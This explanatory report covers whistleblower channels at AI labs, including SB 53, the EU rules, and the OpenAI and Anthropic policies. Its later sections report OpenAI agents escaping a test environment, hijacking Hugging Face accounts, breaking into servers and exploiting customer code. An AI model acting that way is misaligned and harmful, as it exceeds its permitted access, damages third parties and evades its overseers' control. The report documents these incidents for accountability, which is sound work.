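# Protected internal reporting channels at AI labs: what they should cover and how to measure whether they work

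## What a protected internal channel is

An internal channel is a way for staff to report a concern within their company, such as a hotline, a compliance team or a board committee. It is protected if a law or company policy forbids punishing people for using it. Banks and airlines have long experience with such systems. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have much less. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, says its anonymous Integrity Line began in April 2024.

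Two questions about these channels are still open. One is which concerns should be protected, which could include skipped safety tests, security breaches, misleading public claims, and vaguer worries. The other is how to tell whether a channel works, since a lack of reports may mean that there are few problems or that employees are afraid to report them.

### The terms

A protected disclosure is a report that qualifies for protection. Whether a report qualifies depends partly on scope, meaning the kinds of concern and the people that a law or policy covers. Contractors are the usual borderline case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that covering contractors may increase accountability but also costs more, since developers may have to build extra reporting channels for them.

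Protection also depends on the belief threshold, which is how sure a reporter must be. US states with whistleblower laws typically require "reasonable cause to believe" the allegation, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. A good-faith standard is looser because it requires only that the reporter be honest, while a reasonable-belief standard also requires that someone with the same information could sensibly have reached the same view. Under either standard, a reporter who turns out to be wrong can keep the protection, which is important because people who report problems at work rarely have all the facts.

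Retaliation is any adverse treatment because of a report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would prohibit firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone for reporting (Princeton CITP, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). Milder forms, such as leaving someone off a meeting invitation, are harder to prove. Showing that the report caused the treatment is difficult because an employer can usually offer another reason. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the company cited their handling of sensitive information, while one of the researchers said they were dismissed for putting safety first (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

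A report is anonymous if nobody else knows who made it, and confidential if the handler knows but must not tell. An investigator can go back to a confidential reporter with questions, but the reporter has to trust the handler. An anonymous reporter doesn't need that trust, but the investigator then needs software that carries messages both ways to follow up.

### The path of one report

In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to release a model in six days. Its safety framework (the lab's published rules for testing models and limiting catastrophic risk) requires a 200-task test of whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. An engineer reading the logs sees that the run stopped after 120 tasks, but the release summary describes a complete test. She doesn't know whether a server failed, a manager approved a shorter run, or somebody was hiding a bad result.

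She may never file her report because she doesn't know that the channel takes technical matters or worries about her confidentiality agreement. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses why lab staff censor themselves, and points to the rewards they share from a release or a rising company valuation. An engineer who delays a launch may be costing her friends money. If she does file, someone has to confirm receipt quickly, or she will reasonably assume that nobody is reading.

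The next step is triage, the initial sorting of reports by seriousness and by who should handle them. Her report could look like a technical complaint or an accusation of fraud. A generalist in human resources may not see why 80 missing tasks matter, and may forward the report to the head of testing, who may be the person who stopped the run. Sending it to the legal department also carries a risk. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, warns that company lawyers must serve the company's interest and not the reporter's. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports lab insiders, quotes this warning in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

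The investigator then has to find out who stopped the run, why, and whether the missing tasks could have changed the result. The investigator must be able to read evaluation logs, have permission to see them, and not work for the people being investigated. A lab may have very few such people. The investigation can also expose the engineer even if nobody names her. If only five people opened those logs this week, the testing team can infer that she is one of them as soon as the investigator asks about the run.

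If the investigator confirms the gap, someone with the power to delay the release must hear about it in time to decide what to do. A month-long investigation is too slow if the launch is six days away. Management might reasonably conclude that 120 tasks were enough. But it is a problem if the person deciding is mainly responsible for meeting the launch date, or if nobody writes down the reasons, since no one can then check later whether the decision was sensible.

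Feedback means telling the engineer what happened. If she hears nothing, she can't know whether the lab fixed the problem or ignored it, and she will probably tell colleagues that reporting is pointless. AIWI found that OpenAI's current policy promises an acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days. This is an improvement on its 2024 policy but still slow for a case like this one.

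Finally, she may think the decision is wrong and want to appeal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes three levels of escalation for outside evaluators who work within labs: a senior employee responsible for safety, then an independent oversight body, then, in exceptional cases, a government body. A similar process would suit an employee. Without one, she can only drop the matter, resign or take it outside the company.

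### Two models

Companies and regulators have built reporting channels on two quite different plans.

A misconduct hotline is used to investigate whether someone broke a rule. It is the usual model in finance and is designed for fraud, harassment and falsified records. Each case has an accused person, evidence, a finding and perhaps a punishment. OpenAI's safety framework follows this pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the company commits to investigating reported breaches and taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where it substantiates them.

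An incident reporting system collects errors, hazards and near misses in order to learn from them, usually without blame. It is the usual model in aviation. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator, takes confidential reports of safety incidents. Bommasani and colleagues list what the designers of such a system must settle: which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the results. No single report has to prove anything, because the value lies in the accumulation. Twenty reports of interrupted tests might reveal that the lab's computing schedule routinely cuts them off, which is nobody's misconduct. (NASA's system serves a whole industry from outside the companies, so a lab that copied it internally would be adapting it considerably.)

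A hotline investigator who received the engineer's report would ask whether the head of testing violated the framework. If he had authority to shorten the run, the investigator would close the case as unsubstantiated, and the 80 tasks might stay undone. An incident analyst would ask why the run stopped and whether other runs had stopped the same way, and would be more likely to get the test finished. But if the head of testing knowingly misdescribed the result, a blame-free system would record the deception as an incident, just as it would a server fault. The engineer can't tell which situation she is in when she files, so the people doing triage have to be able to send her report to either an investigator or an analyst.

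### Why AI labs are a hard case

Many of the harms that lab staff fear would not involve breaking the law, but existing whistleblower protections mostly cover legal violations. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which may create a clear risk and still be legal. California's general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a breach of any law, internally or to the government, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that it doesn't cover serious public dangers that involve no breach. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, fills part of that gap for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

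During a recent cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether current US law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

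Few people can see a safety problem at an AI lab. Drivers eventually discover that a car is unsafe, but only people with access to the logs can see that a test of a model's weapons capabilities was cut short. If they keep quiet, no one else may be able to report it. Because so few people have that access, the contents of a report can also identify its author, even if the software hides her name.

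The evidence is secret, sometimes for good reason. The engineer's logs may contain a model's answers to questions about pathogens, which nobody should publish. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation replicate a system, from the wider class of confidential information. That class includes internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive advantage. On his definitions, the fact that a run stopped at task 120 is confidential but probably not a trade secret. A broad confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing both, and LawAI warns that such agreements can make a whistleblower statute ineffective unless the statute makes them unenforceable.

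Secrecy makes the internal channel more important at AI labs than elsewhere, because a colleague with the right access can look at the logs without anyone breaching a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy also gives outsiders little chance of noticing when the channel fails.

### How the subject arose

The exit papers OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff brought these problems to public attention. Employees who left with vested equity (a stake they had already earned) had to sign a general release within 60 days to keep it. The release barred them from disparaging the company to any third party or revealing the release's terms. If they broke it, OpenAI could take the equity back. They could still give information to state and federal agencies, so the release mainly restricted what they could say to the press, the public and other researchers.

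Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the agreement and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former staff it would not cancel vested equity, released most of them from the non-disparagement terms and apologised.

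On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that, without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, and that confidentiality agreements left them free to complain only to the companies that might be at fault. They asked the labs for four commitments:

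- to stop making or enforcing agreements that bar risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

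The signatories asked that staff be free to make confidential information public until an adequate anonymous process exists. They accepted that staff should use such a process first once it exists. Staff's freedom to go public therefore depends largely on what counts as "adequate", and the signatories did not explain how to test for it.

### A promise and a legal right

An American employee may have no way to enforce a company's policy against retaliation. Most US employment is at-will, which means the employer can dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI notes that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. It adds that technology companies' contracts normally contain such disclaimers.

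A legal right comes from a statute, and the statute's exact wording determines who has that right. The leading example is *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, decided by the US Supreme Court in February 2018. Paul Somers told senior management at Digital Realty, a property company, that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls in violation of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud. The company dismissed him, which he said was retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report only internally, but gives them just 180 days to act. Somers sued after seven months, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*. He relied instead on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator. Because Somers had not done that, all nine justices ruled against him.

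The ruling left the Sarbanes-Oxley protection for internal reports in place, so it is narrower than people sometimes suggest. But employees gain Dodd-Frank's protection only if they report to the SEC, which gives them a reason not to go to the company first. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018) warned that the decision could discourage staff from trying to resolve complaints in-house.

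AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that the employee had reported internally in more than nine out of ten corporate retaliation cases brought under federal whistleblower statutes. This is limited evidence that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones, because if most employees tell their employer first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if the risk per report is the same.

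Dodd-Frank would not protect the hypothetical engineer, because she told only her own company. Sarbanes-Oxley might protect her if her employer were a listed company and she reasonably believed that the false test summary amounted to fraud against its shareholders. Otherwise she would depend on state law and her employer's promises.

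## What laws and company policies cover now

If the engineer works in California, the state law that matters most to her is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It protects some staff who warn of catastrophic dangers and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Whether she can rely on it depends on its definitions, which differ considerably from those in European law and the labs' own policies.

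### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large ones have to provide the anonymous channel, and there may be very few of them. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, knew of two frontier developers from public information as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. (xAI has since become part of SpaceX. Because affiliates' revenue counts, it is probably large now too.)

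The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks courts may have to decide how many people that includes. A broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one would include only the safety team, or even just those on it who work on catastrophic risk. An engineer who reads the logs of a biological-weapons test is probably a covered employee, but a colleague in marketing probably isn't.

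A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm also has to come about in one of these ways:

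- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Some very bad outcomes fall outside this list. The Institute for Law & AI points out that even a very large cyberattack is not a catastrophic risk under the Act if a human directs it with a model's help. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents are not covered either.

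Covered employees can also report the developer's violations of SB 53's other rules, which may be more useful in practice because it doesn't require estimating how many people could die. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. If the engineer's employer published a summary describing the 120-task test as complete, she would have a plausible violation to report.

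Staff who are not covered employees under SB 53, such as someone in marketing, may still have some protection, because SB 53 leaves in force California's general whistleblower statute, which covers breaches of any law. On the Institute for Law & AI's reading, any employee is protected when reporting a misleading safety claim, but only covered employees are protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

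Coverage of security concerns is patchier, partly because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts for this duty only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage is enough under the definition used to decide who is a covered employee. So a security engineer can be a covered employee because her job is to prevent the theft of weights, but her employer has no duty under SB 53 to report a theft that hurt nobody. If the company hid that theft, she would have to argue that it created a catastrophic risk, or find another law the company had broken.

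#### The channel

California requires a large developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

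There is no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation. A monthly update would be some help to an engineer with a long-running security concern, but if the concern is about a launch six days away, the update could easily arrive after the launch.

The Act does not define "reasonable" either. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also warns that companies can probably work out who filed a report, particularly if only covered employees have access, and that the Act does not forbid them from trying.

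SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the anonymous channel than for winning a retaliation claim. An employee may file an anonymous report if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but to win a retaliation claim she needs "reasonable cause to believe" it. If her belief was honest but poorly founded, and the company identified and punished her, she might have no claim under the section that created the channel, even though she used it properly.

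An employee who meets the threshold has a fairly strong position in court. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees if she wins. The state's penalty for retaliation is weaker. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI, while other violations of SB 53 can cost $1 million each.

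From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. It will cover only reports the Attorney General has reviewed. Concerns raised only inside a company go to its directors each quarter, and SB 53 does not require anyone to publish even a count of them.

### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 were considerably broader than the final law and protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Jason Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed.

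The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes that legislators made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

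Several early supporters objected. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower definition of who can be a whistleblower was "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk would cause enough damage to qualify. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) called the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and predicted long, expensive litigation over them. She noted that the Dodd-Frank Act sets no monetary threshold for protection from retaliation.

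Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the final text to the San Francisco Public Press, saying that if too many people qualify for protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that labs had legitimate worries about trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also defended the bill, calling it a bold step because it protects reports about safety practices that may be legal. He said he could not recall why the late changes were made.

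The enacted law appears to protect covered employees who report a problem before it has hurt anyone. Winshell's harshest criticism is that the problem must usually have injured or killed someone first, but the injury requirement is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who is a covered employee and which incidents the company must report to the state. A covered employee may report a danger or a violation, and neither requires that anyone has been hurt. When Winshell asked Wiener whether the law protects warnings before harm occurs, Wiener answered that he thought "it would be before or after".

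Rosenberg's objection is stronger, though the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. In practice, employees can't easily tell whether a novel risk meets the threshold, and cautious ones may not report it.

The removal of contractors from SB 53 leaves some of the people who test models for safety without the law's protection if they report a bad result, unless a court decides that a long-term contractor is really an employee. Labs often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to the Institute for Law & AI.

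### The European rules

People who work under EU contracts have had broader protection since 2 August 2026, when the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) began to expressly cover breaches of the AI Act. The directive sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, explain that it protects employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which could matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

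The reporter needs reasonable cause to believe that the information was true and showed a breach. If her employer punishes her, the employer has to show that the punishment was unrelated to the report.

The European Union requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Article 8 of the Directive, as Better Regulation reproduces it, requires companies to open the channel to their workers but lets them decide whether to open it to other groups, such as suppliers. A supplier's employee may therefore be protected from retaliation but have no right to use the internal channel.

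She can go to a public authority without trying the company first. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the most capable models, has its own whistleblower tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether it can handle the case, and normally gives feedback within three months. Unlike SB 53, the Directive also in limited circumstances protects people who go public, for example after an authority has failed to act or when the public is in imminent danger.

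The Directive's main limit is that it covers only reports about breaches of EU law. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee reporting that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which would violate Article 55 of the AI Act. They consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks from models used only inside a company. That is a serious gap if a lab uses its most capable systems internally for months before release.

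Protection may also vary by country, since each member state writes the Directive into its own law. A 2024 Commission report found that several states needed to improve their rules on which breaches people can report and their measures against retaliation.

### New York and Washington

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state will rely on its existing law to protect whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no 50-death threshold, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. New York staff may therefore have wider protection than Californians, but the whistleblower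 law does not require labs to provide an anonymous channel or monthly updates.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a proposal in 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to improve it. Luskin writes that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a potential AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill would also void agreements that force disputes over these reports into private arbitration, whereas SB 53 permits such agreements.

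### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) applies to employees, interns, agents and outside workers. They can report misconduct, including breaches of law or company policy, and AI safety concerns, including any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI handles these two kinds of report quite differently.

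When a report alleges misconduct, the company checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. In some kinds of cases, the company may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

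When someone raises an AI safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team consults experts to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or take the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this review "is not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review ends but sets no deadline. Only the misconduct procedure has targets for acknowledging a report within two business days and providing an update within 30 days.

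There is a reasonable case for treating safety concerns this way, since many are disagreements about judgment. But the review checks whether the right people made the decision, and well-informed senior staff can still make a bad one.

The compliance team's choice of track also depends on whether a violation was intentional, which the reporter often can't know. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. At OpenAI, the engineer's report would get a formal investigation and a 30-day target if someone had deliberately cut the test short in breach of policy, but the informal review if a server failure had ended it.

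OpenAI's policy protects concerns raised in "good faith", which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. That is a stricter test than the term first suggests. The policy does not protect knowingly false reports, and it is unclear whether it protects honest reports with a weak basis.

OpenAI counts subtle mistreatment, such as isolating someone, as retaliation. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is understandable, since reporting a concern shouldn't make anyone immune to criticism. But a manager who wanted to retaliate would probably claim to be doing one of those two things.

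Staff may report to government bodies without telling the company first. Outside the EU appendix, the policy does not protect staff who go to the press.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

In November 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a whistleblowing policy but had not published it. It published one the next month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says the policy covers suspected noncompliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its safety framework. An employee who wants an investigation has to make a formal report, because an informal conversation about compliance does not start one. The policy also provides for testing the hotline.

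Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, staff can report anonymously or by name and choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the framework, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation.

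Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on all reports of potential noncompliance, whether or not an investigation substantiated them. This is useful because directors who saw only confirmed cases could not tell if the company was dismissing too many reports. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

OpenAI accepts almost any safety concern but promises only an informal review for most of them. Anthropic promises a proper investigation, but only of departures from its own framework. Its policy therefore doesn't cover an employee's concern that the framework itself is too weak, whereas an OpenAI employee could report the equivalent concern.

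Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also describes a bug bounty programme and a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, but these are for outsiders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about how the other large labs handle safety concerns. Google, Microsoft and Meta have general codes of conduct that invite reports of misconduct and forbid retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires them, as listed companies, to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. Because these channels are for reporting misconduct, they would cover a skipped safety test if it broke a law or a company rule, but might not cover a dangerous decision that was lawful.

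xAI's clearest obligations come from SB 53. As a frontier developer, it must not retaliate against covered employees, and if it now qualifies as a large frontier developer, it must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### Five concerns compared

The table shows how each text treats five concerns an employee might have. "Named" means that the text, or the law it enforces, mentions that kind of concern. "Implied" means the concern could qualify under a broader category, and "absent" means the text does not clearly cover it. Some "implied" entries are judgments that a court or a compliance team could dispute.

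| Text | Safety test results | Weak company security | Hidden security incident | Misleading public claim | Framework noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Named | Implied | Named, if it caused injury or death | Named | Named |
| EU Directive with AI Act | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| New York's general law with RAISE | Implied | Implied | Named, if it is a critical safety incident | Implied | Implied |
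| Federal bill | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied, if unlawful | Implied, if dangerous |
| OpenAI policy | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Anthropic RSP 3.0 | Implied | Implied | Absent | Implied | Named |

The American laws and the lab policies address weak company security less directly than any other concern. OpenAI lists many security violations as misconduct, such as bypassing access controls or mishandling restricted data, but these are violations by individual employees. An OpenAI employee who thinks the whole company's defences are too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service would have to use the safety track. An Anthropic employee with the same concern would have to show that the company had departed from the protections it had promised.

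The lab policies also don't clearly cover misleading public claims. An OpenAI employee could argue that a false safety claim was misconduct because it was unlawful. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with a large number of employees and notes that they can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Those employees can compare the two versions, but this arrangement doesn't cover an executive's interview or a marketing page.

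### When the framework changes

Where scope depends on a company's framework, the company can change what its staff may report by editing that framework. For example, Anthropic's changelog shows that until October 2024 the RSP called for comprehensive risk assessments every three months. The company then changed the interval to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made teams prioritise frequent evaluations, and the change may well have been a good decision. But a five-month gap between assessments would have been noncompliance under the old text and could be compliant under the new one, so an employee who thought the change was a bad decision could no longer report the gap as noncompliance.

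Version 3.0 made a larger change by separating the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone. The previous framework committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 also introduced a roadmap of public safety goals that are "not hard commitments". Missing one of those goals would probably not count as noncompliance, though failing to disclose the miss might.

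Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, issuing version 3.1 on 2 April 2026 and reaching version 3.4 by 8 July. An employee with a concern first has to work out which version was in force when the problem occurred.

SB 53 has the same weakness to some extent, since it requires large developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. They must, however, publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 commitments in a separate document from its RSP, so a breach of the RSP is not automatically a breach of state law. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger does not depend on any framework, and neither does OpenAI's safety track.

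### Outside ratings

The highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades combine many aspects of safety, so readers can learn little from them about reporting channels. They are also out of date on this subject, because the institute collected its evidence in November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own.

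The Future of Life Institute also looks at how companies have treated people who spoke up. One entry concerns an Alibaba employee whose public accusations led to a harassment scandal. According to the institute, the chief executive called the incident "shameful" and promised zero tolerance for harassment, but did not address the retaliation against her. A vice president who had resigned over the scandal later sued her for defamation.

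## Concerns raised inside AI labs and what became of them

A written policy is weak evidence of how a company will treat the people who use it. Cases in which staff raised a concern are better evidence. A few dozen such cases at AI companies are publicly known, mostly through journalists who relied on anonymous sources, so it is often unclear whom the employee told first. OpenAI appears in more of them than any other lab, perhaps because it has had more problems or because its staff talk to reporters more.

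### Safety tests

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the catastrophic-risk tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. Members of the safety team told the paper they had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI had opened its anonymous Integrity Line a month before the launch, but it isn't known whether any of the testers used it. In response to the story, Senator Grassley wrote to Altman to ask what OpenAI had changed in its staff agreements so that employees could take concerns to federal regulators without penalty, according to a later Post article carried by the Press Herald (2024).

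A similar complaint from 2025 is better documented. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of press reports based largely on unnamed insiders, summarises a Financial Times story from that April. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. This worried them because testers who previously had six months had found some dangerous capabilities only after two. The eight also objected that OpenAI ran tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released.

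OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it launched. AIWI notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, corroborated the insiders' account. Nobody has shown that the shorter tests missed a danger, but this would be hard to show without also running the longer tests.

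At xAI, staff warned about a harm that outsiders could check more easily. AIWI summarises a Washington Post story from February 2026 in which former employees said that safety teams had "repeatedly warned management" that people could use the company's AI tools to make child sexual abuse material. xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. Five months before the Post story, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that users asked the company's chatbot, Grok, for such material, which it sometimes produced. The warnings so seem to have been correct. French police raided xAI's offices days after the Post story. AIWI did not contact the companies and records no reply from xAI.

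### Security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, and after a serious security incident he sent it to board members. By his account, human resources then gave him a formal warning for sending it to the board, and when OpenAI fired him in 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason.

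OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner over a leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which he said was normal practice at the company. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. It also said it disagreed with his description of its security.

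The same New York Times article disclosed that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April, more than a year before the public found out. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they did not inform the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach before Aschenbrenner joined. The breach supports his general view that outsiders could get in, but it doesn't show that a government could have stolen a model.

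The clearest case of staff warning about a problem before it caused harm occurred at OpenAI. In summer 2026, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to messages viewed by reporters for The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that no extra security measures followed, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

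Outsiders learned about the incidents slowly:

- **May 2026.** OpenAI agents hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for vulnerabilities, nearly two months before the main attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).
- **July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice for a week. OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, writes Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece with two co-authors. A second company, Modal Labs, then told Reuters that OpenAI's model had exploited a customer's code on its platform (Common Dreams carried the story).
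- **26 August.** OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a brief independent investigation.
- **September.** Press reports revealed further incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. OpenAI had kept at least one of these quiet for weeks. Altman's answer on the delays, which Koch quotes, was "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."
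- **29 September.** The New York Times published its story about the two employees.

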